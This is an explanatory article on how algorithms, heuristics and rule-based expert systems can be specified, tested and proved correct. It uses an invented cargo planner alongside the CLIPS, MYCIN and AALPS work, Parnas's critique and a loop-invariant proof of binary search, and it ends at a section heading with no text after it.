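# Verifying algorithms, heuristics and encoded knowledge: which methods work for each, and why rule-based components are hard to test

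## Algorithms, heuristics and encoded knowledge: the three things to be checked

Software verification checks a program against its specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to settle whether it does it. How thoroughly a program can be checked depends on what it contains. Algorithms are exact procedures, heuristics are rules of thumb, and encoded knowledge consists of facts or rules that a programmer took from an expert, a law or a manual. Engineers had to consider how to check encoded rules in the 1980s, when expert systems came into use. These programs do a specialist's work, such as diagnosing a disease or configuring a computer, mostly by applying rules that specialists supplied. Engineers disagreed about whether expert systems were harder or easier to check than ordinary software.

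An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure meant to give a correct answer for every permitted input. A heuristic is a procedure that usually gives a good answer quickly, but doesn't guarantee the best answer or any answer at all. Encoded knowledge is the set of facts and rules about the world that a program stores as data and uses to draw conclusions. In everyday speech, "algorithm" covers anything a computer runs, including heuristics, but anyone checking a program needs the narrower meaning, because a single wrong answer proves an algorithm incorrect, while a heuristic can give a poor answer and still work as its author intended.

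The distinction matters in European Union law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify systems that reason from "rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts" as AI, and give early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. The definition excludes systems based on "classical heuristics", which the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises as experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions efficiently.

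### A cargo planner that contains all three

As an invented example, a program plans how to load pallets into a freight aircraft with two holds. Its packing routine takes the pallets from heaviest to lightest and puts each into the first hold with enough capacity left. Each hold takes 10 tonnes, and the six pallets weigh 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 tonnes. The routine puts both 4-tonne pallets in the forward hold, which leaves 2 tonnes of capacity there, too little for any other pallet. Three of the 3-tonne pallets go in the aft hold and the fourth is left behind, although all six would have fitted with one 4-tonne and two 3-tonne pallets in each hold. The routine worked as designed, but it is a heuristic and does badly on this load.

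Another routine computes the centre of gravity of the cargo. It multiplies each weight *w* by its distance *x* from the nose, adds up the products and divides by the total weight:

centre of gravity = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For the plan above, with 8 tonnes at 8 metres and 9 tonnes at 20 metres, the answer is 244/17, or about 14.4 metres. This is an algorithm: for positive weights there is one right answer, and the routine either produces it or contains a mistake. (An empty aircraft would make it divide by zero, so somebody has to decide whether an empty aircraft is a permitted input.)

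The planner also holds a list of goods that must not travel together, such as oxidisers and flammable liquids. This list is encoded knowledge. It can be wrong even when all the code is correct, because someone miscopied it or because the regulation has since changed.

One program often mixes all three, sometimes within a single line. A line that tests whether the centre of gravity lies between 13.5 and 14.8 metres combines the result of an algorithm with two numbers from the aircraft's manual. Proving the arithmetic correct does not check either number. The ban on mixing oxidisers with flammable liquids might be an if-statement inside the packing routine, where people are unlikely to look for a regulation.

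*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes this as the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge and illustrates it with temperature conversion. A conventional program contains one procedure for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse. A knowledge-based program can store the single equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and leave a general reasoning component to solve it in either direction. The equation can then be read and checked by itself, but the answer also depends on the reasoning component.

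A checker's first job is to divide the program into its parts and decide what would count as an error in each. The centre-of-gravity routine is wrong if it gives even one incorrect result. The packing routine might count as wrong if it produces a plan that breaks a limit no plan may break (a minimum requirement), or if its plans are on the whole worse than the loaders can accept. The list of forbidden combinations is wrong if it disagrees with the regulation.

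Checking also has two aims, verification and validation, which the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A planner could pass verification by meeting every line of its specification, yet fail validation because it loaded the pallets for the first stop behind those for the last, if nobody had written down the order of unloading. Morell (1989) concludes in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* that nobody can verify a program without documentation, though users can still validate it by trying it in the field. Expert systems often had no specification. Rushby quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, on the vicious circle that followed: customers did not demand verification because no one knew how to do it, no one knew how because no one had tried, and no one tried because customers did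 not demand it.

### How a rule-based program runs

A rule-based program keeps its knowledge in a rule base, a set of if-then rules. A separate, general-purpose part, the inference engine, works out which rules apply and carries them out. CLIPS, a tool for building expert systems that NASA developed in the 1980s, is typical. The *CLIPS User's Guide* describes the cycle. The engine compares the conditions of all rules with the facts in memory and places every rule that matches on a list called the agenda. It then selects one rule and "fires" it by performing its actions, which may add or remove facts. New facts can make further rules match and can remove others from the agenda. The engine keeps selecting rules until the agenda is empty. When several rules could fire at once, the engine's method for choosing among them is called conflict resolution.

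Three rules are enough to show why the choice matters. Let the cargo planner contain these:

- Rule 1: if a pallet contains solvent, record it as flammable.
- Rule 2: if a pallet is flammable and has no hold yet, assign it to the aft hold.
- Rule 3: if a pallet needs cooling and has no hold yet, assign it to the forward hold.

A clerk enters three facts about pallet 7 in this order: it has no hold yet, it needs cooling, and it contains solvent. By default, CLIPS uses the depth strategy, which runs the most recently matched rule first among rules of equal priority.

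| Cycle | Rules on the agenda | Rule that fires | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 (matched last) | Pallet 7 is flammable |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 (matched last) | Pallet 7 is in the aft hold and no longer lacks one |
| 3 | none | none | The run ends |

Rule 1 does not fire again in the later cycles, because the engine fires a rule only once on the same facts. Rule 3 drops off the agenda once the pallet has a hold.

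If the clerk enters the solvent before the cooling, rule 3 matches last, so it fires first and sends the pallet to the forward hold. Rule 1 then records the pallet as flammable, but rule 2 no longer applies, and the run ends with a flammable pallet in the forward hold. The facts and rules are the same as before, each rule looks sensible alone, and the engine has worked correctly both times.

CLIPS has seven such strategies, and according to the *CLIPS User's Guide* it is difficult to say that one is clearly better without considering the application. A programmer can also give rules a priority number, called salience. Giving rules 1 and 2 a higher salience than rule 3 would send pallet 7 aft in either order of entry. But the judgement that fire risk outranks cooling would then be recorded only as a number and would not appear in any of the three sentences.

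Rushby treats this as a general weakness. The choice among rules can depend on small differences in the input, or even on irrelevant content in the knowledge base, so very similar inputs can produce very different outputs. It is therefore risky to predict the program's behavior on the next case from successful tests.

### Parnas's argument against rules taken from people

Rushby's report quotes the sceptical case on its second page, from an earlier set of eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). David Parnas had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and he submitted the essays when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its planned missile shield.

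In one essay, Parnas distinguishes two meanings of artificial intelligence. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a set of techniques called "heuristic or rule-based programming". Developers study human experts, usually by asking them for their rules, and write a program that tries to follow those rules. Speech recognition built on probability theory is only AI-1, while a heuristic program for a task that already has a known algorithm is only AI-2. Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1 but objected to AI-2.

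Parnas objected that rules obtained by studying people "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Developers then work by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules do not handle. The result is usually a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict, and nobody ever knows when it will fail.

Pallet 7 shows how the patching can go wrong. A developer who finds the flammable pallet in the forward hold might add the exception "unless the pallet is recorded as flammable" to rule 3. The exception looks right but has no effect, because in the run that went wrong, rule 3 fires before rule 1 has recorded anything. It is also unclear whether the aft hold is the right place for a pallet that needs cooling. The rule base lacks a rule for goods that are both flammable and perishable, and the developer learns this only when such a pallet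 turns up.

Parnas argued from experience and gave no measurements. The AI-2 programs he had examined closely handled a few obvious cases and failed in general. Everybody cited the same expert system as a practical success, a program that configured VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital. Parnas had read a report that it had become "a maintenance nightmare". In a later column for Communications of the ACM, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he recalled the early attempts at character recognition. Developers asked readers how they told an 8 from a B, but the rules the readers proposed consistently failed when programmed. People could recognize the characters but could not explain how they did it. Psychologists had reported much the same, and Rushby cites Cooke and McDonald for ample evidence that people often cannot describe their own mental processes accurately.

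This supports "inaccurate" fairly well for rules that an expert produces by introspection. It bears less on a list copied from a regulation, where no one has to guess how an expert thinks, though a regulation can still contradict itself or leave cases out. AI-2 puts heuristics and encoded knowledge under one heading, but the argument does not apply equally to both.

In the lecture slides *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) also allows heuristics, but only when the correctness of the results does not depend on the correctness of the heuristic choices. A heuristic may pick among several solutions that the specification accepts, or it may speed up a search that will in any case either find a solution or establish that there is none. The cargo planner's packing routine meets this rule as long as it only proposes plans and other routines reject any that are unbalanced or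 break the list. It no longer meets the rule if the planner reports "this cargo does not fit", because that report would be false for the six pallets above.

The 1985 essays were not optimistic about verifying algorithms. The proofs of correctness that Parnas had seen were for programs well under 500 lines long that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. Together, the essays imply that in practice people manage to verify simple algorithms, but not heuristics or rules.

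### The argument that rules are easier to verify

Many builders of knowledge-based systems believed these systems were easier to verify, and Morell lists "more easily verified systems" among their frequently cited advantages, along with faster development and easier modification. One argument is that the knowledge is separate from the engine. An engine bought off the shelf may need no further verification, and because all the knowledge has one uniform format, engineers can write tools that check it for desired properties. Another argument is that rules are declarative. Each rule states what holds under certain conditions without prescribing the order of the steps, so an expert who cannot program should be able to judge it.

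A small experiment at NASA lent this some support. In *Traditional Versus Rule-Based Programming Techniques*, Ricks and Abbott (1987) wrote the same program in both styles to decide which optional items to show on a cockpit display. For example, a pointer for the reference altitude appeared only when the aircraft was climbing, the control mode was automatic vertical path, the navigation path was valid and a certain switch was on. The rule-based version was slower, needing 4*K* + 2 steps to test *K* conditions where the conventional program needed *K*. But it was easier to modify, because a utility could insert a new rule as data. In the conventional version, the programmer had to search through nested if-statements by hand and work out the side effects.

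The finding on verification is weaker. Ricks and Abbott assessed ease of verification subjectively and did not count how many errors a checker would find in either version. Their application was also an easy case, because every conclusion was at the end of a decision-tree branch and switched on a display item, so the rules did not feed one another the way rule 1 feeds rule 2.

Rushby doubted that working systems remain declarative. To gain speed, the makers of rule and logic languages add features that control the order of execution, until a program's meaning is as obscure as in any conventional language. To save time, the standard engines for Prolog, a language based on logic, even omit a check that sound deduction requires. Morell lists the advantages but also notes that whether one piece of knowledge is correct can depend on its relation to others, and that some of those relations do not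 appear in the knowledge base because the engine creates them.

*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993), a survey of the field, takes a middle view. Following Fox (1990), it calls the suggestion that expert systems are easy to verify and validate because they are declarative "only marginally true". A small rule-based program may be easier to verify than a large FORTRAN program, but that comparison changes the size as well as the style. Large expert systems have the same verification problems as any large software project. Tools can search a rule base for anomalies, which are patterns that suggest an error, but O'Keefe and O'Leary note that specifications of what an off-the-shelf engine actually does are rare, so trust in these engines is not fully supported.

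In their view, an expert system can be harder to validate than much traditional software because it is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge. Engineers might remove every bug from the software and still have a model that is wrong about the cargo.

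## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Tests, proofs and expert reviews depend on someone having decided what the program should do, and with expert systems, often nobody had. Rushby notes that a system in daily use can therefore fail without anyone noticing, because its users don't know what the correct behaviour would be. Almost any diagnosis can look reasonable at the time, and the error emerges much later, during an autopsy or when a mechanic takes the engine apart.

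### Specifications for the cargo planner

Some parts of the cargo planner are easy to specify. The packing routine begins by sorting the pallets from heaviest to lightest, and sorting has a complete specification in two lines:

- No pallet in the output is heavier than the one before it.
- The output contains exactly the pallets that were in the input.

The second line is easy to forget, but without it a routine that always returned an empty list would count as correct. A checker that tests both lines can verify any output, regardless of how the routine sorts.

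For one or more pallets with positive weights, the centre-of-gravity routine must return a result within a centimetre of the formula's value. For an empty aircraft, it must report that there is no cargo. The tolerance allows for rounding, and an engineer who knows the aircraft should choose it because a programmer can't tell whether a centimetre matters.

For the packing routine as a whole, nobody can write down the right plan in advance. But every plan must meet certain conditions:

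- Each pallet is either in one hold or on the list of pallets left behind.
- No hold carries more than 10 tonnes.
- The cargo's centre of gravity lies between 13.5 and 14.8 metres from the nose.
- No hold contains two kinds of goods that must not travel together.

Plans that meet these conditions can still be better or worse than one another. The plan that left a 3-tonne pallet behind meets the weight and balance limits, with its centre of gravity at 14.4 metres. The plan that takes all six pallets also meets them, with its centre of gravity at 14.0 metres, and is clearly better. With sixty pallets and several stops, the best plan may be unknown, and loaders may disagree about whether it is worth leaving one pallet behind to unload faster.

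The specification for the list of forbidden combinations must name an edition of the regulation and require the list to contain every pair that edition forbids and no others.

Suppose the planner also contains a diagnostic rule from an experienced loader: if scales under the wheels show the load further forward than planned, suspect that a pallet in the forward hold is heavier than its label. At first, the rule's only specification is that other experienced loaders agree with it, because it isn't based on any regulation or formula.

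### Minimum and desired requirements

Rushby also quotes Green and Keyes on the difficulties behind the vicious circle that kept customers from demanding verification. Customers often bought expert systems without fully understanding their own needs, and some omitted requirements as too constraining or not worth the cost. Developers then refined the system in discussion with the customer, so the requirements changed quickly or went unrecorded, and anyone designing a test procedure had to guess. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, likewise attributes most of the verification problems peculiar to knowledge-based systems to the lack of a clear specification, since practitioners often cannot explain the judgements they make.

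Rushby proposed to break the circle by dividing the requirements into two kinds, so that the vague ones no longer delay the precise ones. Service requirements cover matters such as input and output formats, speed and the explanations a user can ask for. Developers can state these as rigorously for an expert system as for any other program. Competency requirements concern knowledge or involve comparison with human skill, such as diagnosing machine faults as well as the factory's own experts do. Rushby accepted that these might have to stay vague. For the cargo planner, returning a plan within 30 seconds is a service requirement and packing well is a competency requirement.

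Rushby then divided competency requirements into desired and minimum ones. A desired requirement describes how well the program should perform, usually relative to human experts. A minimum requirement limits how badly it may perform, and often resembles a safety specification. Rushby thought that whether people accept AI software for critical work might depend on stating minimum requirements precisely and demonstrating that the program meets them.

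His example was the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), a real cargo planner from his own institute, SRI International. AALPS produced schedules and layouts for loading army divisions, including tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. A near-optimum load was hard to define, and determining whether a given plan was optimal was even harder. Safe balance was much easier to define. Crews might drop the equipment by parachute, so the aircraft had to remain stable while they moved heavy items around inside it and then released them. At minimum, the aircraft's trim, its balance in flight, had to stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading. A second program could test this by reading the plan and computing the centre of gravity for each stage.

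The words "at every stage" matter a good deal, as the invented planner shows. With 10 tonnes at 8 metres and 10 tonnes at 20 metres, the cargo balances at 14.0 metres, comfortably within the limits. If the crew drops one 3-tonne pallet from the forward hold, the centre of gravity moves to

(7 × 8 + 10 × 20) / 17 = 256/17, or about 15.1 metres,

which is too far back. Dropping a 3-tonne pallet from the aft hold first moves it to about 12.9 metres, which is too far forward, and starting with a 4-tonne pallet is worse in either direction. A specification that mentioned only take-off would accept this plan, although every possible first drop breaks the limit.

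Minimum requirements are not enough on their own, because a planner that left every pallet on the ground would never unbalance an aircraft. Rushby's model statement therefore combines an expectation that the system generally gets as much material aboard as an experienced quartermaster with a guarantee that it never puts the centre of gravity outside the allowed range.

Rushby also suggested two minimum requirements for any system that needs rigorous checking. Equivalent inputs should produce equivalent outputs, and every input should produce some output. The system failed the first requirement when it sent pallet 7 to a different hold because the clerk had entered the same facts in another order. Some AI purists objected that people aren't consistent or complete either. Rushby accepted that this might be a valid argument in research, but found it unacceptable for software that advises pilots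 in an emergency.

### Can every problem be specified?

In *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, Partridge and Wilks (1986) argued that some problems cannot be completely specified, even with better methods. They described the ideal of software engineering as "specify, prove, implement, verify". Practising engineers had mostly given up the proof, but they still assumed that a problem could be completely specified and that every run could be clearly judged correct or incorrect. Partridge and Wilks thought that even this weaker assumption failed for parts of AI.

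Partridge and Wilks's main example was natural language. A complete specification of a program that understands English would have to define the set of meaningful sentences. But they argued that speakers can produce meaningful sentences outside any such definition, and do so all the time in everyday conversation. A defender of complete specifications could reply that nobody should write such programs, or that the right formalism will eventually be found. Partridge and Wilks considered the second reply false, and expected most AI researchers to resist the first.

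Partridge and Wilks wanted developers to repeatedly run a program, understand its behaviour, debug it and edit it until it was adequate. This is close to the trial and error that Parnas condemned. Partridge and Wilks knew that their method needed more discipline, and they admitted that a version yielding reliable and maintainable programs was "not close at hand". Among other things, it lacked a way to validate adequacy. They suggested treating adequacy as the absence of major inadequacies.

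That suggestion is close to a minimum requirement. If developers can name the major inadequacies beforehand, they can check for those and leave the rest of the behaviour unspecified, as with AALPS. Rushby thought this was most likely to work for optimization programs, because developers can often check that a solution is valid even when nobody can check that it is the best.

It works less well for language. The requirement that a summary of a loading manual must not lose a safety warning is easy to write down. But to decide whether a reworded sentence still conveys the warning, a checker has to understand the sentence, so the check faces the same difficulty as the original task. Meseguer and Preece were more hopeful about formal specifications, which they thought could support both the verification and the validation of knowledge-based systems. However, developers must first construct a conceptual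 model of the intended system, and Partridge and Wilks would expect them to fail at this for language.

Where experts differ, Lydiard also recommends measuring adequacy instead of correctness, possibly with estimates of how serious and how frequent each kind of mistake is. This at least forces people to say which inadequacies are major. An airline might tolerate a planner that leaves a pallet behind once a week, but not one that unbalances an aircraft once in ten years.

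### Outcomes, simulators and experts as oracles

A tester also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For sorting, a short program that checks the two lines is enough. Desired requirements are harder to check, and the obvious oracle, the actual outcome, is often unusable.

The developers of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, explain in their chapter *The Problem of Evaluation* why they decided not to judge its advice by outcomes. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that none of the specialists expected it. It is unclear in what sense the advice was wrong. Some patients also die despite the best available treatment, and others recover despite a bad one. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be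 mistaken. Outcomes are an unreliable test for cargo too, since a safe landing doesn't show that the load was within limits.

When a program diagnoses faults in a machine, a simulator can sometimes provide the correct answer. Rushby's example is an electrical circuit with an accurate mathematical model. The tester puts a known fault into the model, computes the symptoms, gives only the symptoms to the diagnostic program and compares its diagnosis with the fault. The model could find faults itself by trying every combination until the symptoms match, but that would be too slow for practical use. It is excellent for testing, though, because testers can use it to generate and check any number of cases automatically.

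Such a test can expose a fault in the loader's rule about overweight pallets. The plan puts 10 tonnes in each hold, with the centre of gravity at 14.0 metres. If the tester makes a forward pallet one tonne heavier than its label, the centre of gravity moves forward to 288/21, or 13.71 metres, and the rule correctly gives the diagnosis of an overweight pallet in the forward hold. If the tester instead makes an aft pallet one tonne lighter than its label, the centre of gravity moves to 260/19, or 13.68 metres, and the rule gives the same diagnosis, which is now wrong. The rule doesn't use the total weight, which would distinguish the two cases, at 21 tonnes against 19. A panel of loaders might well have approved the rule without thinking of light pallets.

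The simulator covers only the faults its builders included. If they assumed that pallets stay where the crew puts them, it will never produce a pallet that slides forward during taxiing.

Medicine seldom has such a model, so developers of medical systems turned to experts. O'Keefe and O'Leary reject two shortcuts. The first is to have the expert who supplied the knowledge approve the finished system, which is convenient for legal liability but may not validate anything. The second is to have the system take a professional examination. Examinations mostly test breadth and minimum competence, but most expert systems were deliberately narrow.

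MYCIN's developers found out how hard it is to use experts well. In their first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with infections of the blood and approved just under 75% of it. A second study used ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, and approval was again about 75%. The developers had hoped for 90% before anyone used the program on patients, but they did not know whether a human specialist could have reached that figure. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one commented that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Some reviewers took more than a year to return their forms.

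### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a third study to deal with these problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford worked from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any reference books and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

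Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one set came from a computer. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" includes the first two ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases that most evaluators accepted, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
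|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

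MYCIN ranked first, and the others ranked roughly as one would expect if the ratings measured skill. This is good evidence that MYCIN's choice of drugs for hard meningitis cases was comparable to the specialists', but not that MYCIN was better than the best of them. It beat the leading specialist by two ratings out of 80. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report (p < 0.01) rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the medical student's low score already made that hypothesis implausible.

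The last column is closer to a minimum requirement, because a doctor should never leave a treatable infection untreated. MYCIN met it in all ten cases, but ten cases are very few for testing such a requirement. A program that failed one case in four would still pass ten independent cases about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Yu and colleagues give the small number of cases as their main limitation, and say they used so few because each evaluator had to study ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They add that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, though those were outside the blinded comparison.

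The treatment actually given also met the minimum requirement, much like the planner that never loads anything. The hospital's doctors tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Using several drugs protects against a missed infection but exposes the patient to more side effects. Checking only the minimum requirement would not have revealed the unnecessary drugs.

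MYCIN received a careful summary of each case, so the study did not test whether a doctor at the bedside would enter the right facts. It also did not test whether doctors would follow the advice or get better results for patients, and Yu and colleagues say that MYCIN's acceptability to doctors and its effect on care remained open.

### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

A score of 65% sounds poor until one asks what score was possible. Suppose that on case *i* the most widely accepted answer satisfies a share *mᵢ* of the panel. Over *n* cases, no program can score higher than

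(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n.

If ten loaders judge plans for three cargoes, and ten, eight and six of them respectively prefer the most popular plan for each cargo, a planner's highest possible score is 80%. A planner that always found the most popular plan would appear to fail on a fifth of the judgements.

MYCIN's evaluators disagreed a great deal. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four rejected that choice and would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism. The case counted against MYCIN because its prescription did not win a majority.

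*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same ratings. Two randomly chosen evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The table shows 428 acceptable ratings out of 800, so evaluators approving prescriptions at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators agreed on whether to approve or reject. Individual evaluators were sometimes inconsistent too. In 15 instances they rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22 they rated identical treatments for the same patient differently, perhaps because the doses differed, though they had been told to ignore doses.

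The analysis also scored the evaluators' own treatments, with the other evaluators as judges. They averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. The familiar summary that no human did better than 62.5% is therefore true of the nine human sets of prescriptions in the study, but not of the specialists who judged them. The evaluators may have had an advantage, because nothing stopped them from looking at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, MYCIN's 65% was probably somewhat below the highest achievable score, and the 90% that the developers had originally wanted was probably above it.

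Rushby concludes that if experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, it makes no sense to demand that a program agree with any one of them 90% of the time. He recommends choosing the standard of comparison before building the program and then keeping to it. Otherwise, a developer whose program does poorly can look for a different panel of experts who agree with it more often.

This ceiling applies to agreement with the experts, not to correctness. If an expert is right in 80% of cases, a program that is always right will agree with the expert only 80% of the time, while one that copies the expert's mistakes will score 100%. Where a true answer exists and is practical to obtain, even for a sample of cases, it is worth comparing the program with it as well as with the panel.

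### Simple formulas as a floor

It also helps to know what score a program could reach with hardly any knowledge. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a score like "90% correct" can be meaningless because it depends on the test cases. They say that roughly 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a typical year. On a representative sample, a program that always answered "no bankruptcy" would be correct at least 95% of the time without identifying any of the failing firms.

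A linear model, which multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results, sets a more demanding floor. Psychologists had compared such models with human judgement since the 1950s, and Rushby thought AI researchers knew little of this work. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reprints results Dawes and Corrigan published five years earlier. In one study, 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. They had ten items of information about each student, including test scores, earlier grades and ratings by peers. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

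| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| The human judges, on average | 0.37 |
| Linear models of the judges' own predictions, on average | 0.43 |
| Linear models with random weights, on average | 0.51 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear model fitted to actual grades, tested on other students | 0.57 |
| Linear model fitted to actual grades, tested on the same students | 0.69 |

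Rushby's report overstates the judges' expertise by calling them experts. It also quotes the 0.69 but omits the 0.57, which is the fairer figure for a fitted model because testing a model on the answers used to fit it inflates its score. By the fairer figure, the equal weights did slightly better than the fitted ones.

The equal-weight model is very simple. For each item, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that test scores in the hundreds do not outweigh grades between 3 and 4. It then reverses the sign of any item for which a higher value suggests a worse result, and adds everything up. The random models also had the right signs, and only the sizes of their weights were random.

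More qualified judges did not clearly do better. Dawes reports that an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to Oregon's psychology department correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students, in a comparison of only 23 students. An equal-weight sum of test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings across the full group of 111. Of 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, five beat the equal-weight model and none beat the fitted one.

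Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. The exact weights matter surprisingly little. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. The model still contains the expert's knowledge, because somebody had to choose the facts and the signs of their weights.

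Linear models suit problems where increasing any input tends to increase the result, whatever the other inputs are. Aircraft unloading time probably behaves this way, since more pallets, more weight and more stops all make it longer. Balance does not, because moving a pallet aft helps if the load is too far forward and harms if it is too far back. A linear model would therefore be a good baseline for a rule base that estimates unloading times, but a poor one for the packing routine.

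Rushby knew of only one direct comparison between linear models and an expert system, in which Moninger and colleagues studied forecasts of hailstorm severity from radar images. They built a linear model of each of seven human forecasters from 75 cases. On those cases, six of the seven models did better than the expert system, as did a linear model of the expert system's own forecasts. On a set of 453 cases, the expert system did best, with a correlation of 0.38, but a linear model fitted to the actual storms reached 0.36. A gain of 0.02 may not justify the cost of an expert system, though a linear model cannot explain its answers or recognize an exceptional case.

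Rushby also suggested using a linear model to save the experts' time. Testers run thousands of cases through both the model and the expert system, accept most of the cases on which the two agree, and send the panel the disagreements, which are most likely to reveal errors. Testers should also send the panel a random sample of the agreements, because the expert system may have no rule for an exceptional case that the linear model cannot recognize.

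## Proving an algorithm correct, and how far this has been taken

Testing a program on a sample of cases does not show that it works on the rest. When an algorithm has a complete specification, a checker can prove that the algorithm gives a correct answer for every permitted input.

Engineers write the specification for such a proof in two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the routine starts, and the postcondition is what must then be true when it finishes. For the cargo planner's centre-of-gravity routine, the requirement that weights be positive is a precondition, and the one-centimetre tolerance is part of the postcondition.

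Loops cause most of the difficulty, because a loop may run any number of times and nobody can check every possible run separately. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass leaves true. It is therefore still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

### A proof of binary search

Suppose the planner keeps a list of pallet numbers in ascending order and has to find the position of one number, the key. Binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key and repeats. Programmers often get it wrong. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, quotes the computer scientist Jon Bentley's observation that the first binary search appeared in 1946, but the first one that worked for lists of every length appeared only in 1962. A quiz on the Communications of the ACM blog offered readers a series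 of plausible versions, and the first five were wrong.

Positions count from 0, so a list *a* with *n* entries ends at position *n* − 1:

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:        low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:   high = mid - 1
    else:                   return mid
return "not found"
```

In the list 12, 19, 25, 31, 40, 58, 77, a search for pallet 40 starts with the 31 at position 3 and discards that and everything before it. It then checks the 58 at position 5 and discards that and everything after it. Only position 4 is left, which holds pallet 40.

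The precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition is that if the routine returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns "not found", the key is nowhere in the list. The proof uses the invariant that every entry before position *low* is smaller than the key and every entry after position *high* is larger.

1. At the start, *low* is 0 and *high* is *n* − 1. No entries lie before *low* or after *high*, so the invariant is true.
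2. During a pass, *low* is at most *high*, so *mid* lies between them. If the entry at *mid* is smaller than the key, all the entries before it are smaller too, because the list is in order. Moving *low* to *mid* + 1 therefore passes over nothing but smaller entries, and the invariant stays true. The same argument in reverse covers an entry that is larger than the key.
3. The routine returns *mid* only if the entry there is neither smaller nor larger than the key, so the two are equal. It returns "not found" only when *low* has passed *high*. Every position is then before *low* or after *high*, so by the invariant every entry is either smaller or larger than the key.
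4. Every pass that does not return an answer removes at least position *mid* from the range still under consideration. The range cannot shrink for ever, so the loop ends. In fact each pass at least halves the range, and a list of a million entries needs at most 20 passes.

This proves the routine correct for lists of every length, including the empty list, but only if the precondition holds. Suppose a clerk adds pallet 25 late and the planner puts it at the end, giving 12, 19, 31, 40, 58, 77, 25. A search for pallet 25 looks at 40, 19 and 31 and returns "not found". The proof still holds, because the list is out of order and so doesn't meet the precondition. The error is in whatever part of the planner should have kept the list in order, so a checker has to examine every place that uses the search.

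The same method works on part of the packing heuristic. The statement "neither hold carries more than 10 tonnes" is true when both holds are empty, and it stays true after each pass because the routine only puts a pallet in a hold with enough capacity left. This proves that the planner meets one of its minimum requirements, but not how many pallets stay behind.

### The overflow that the proof missed

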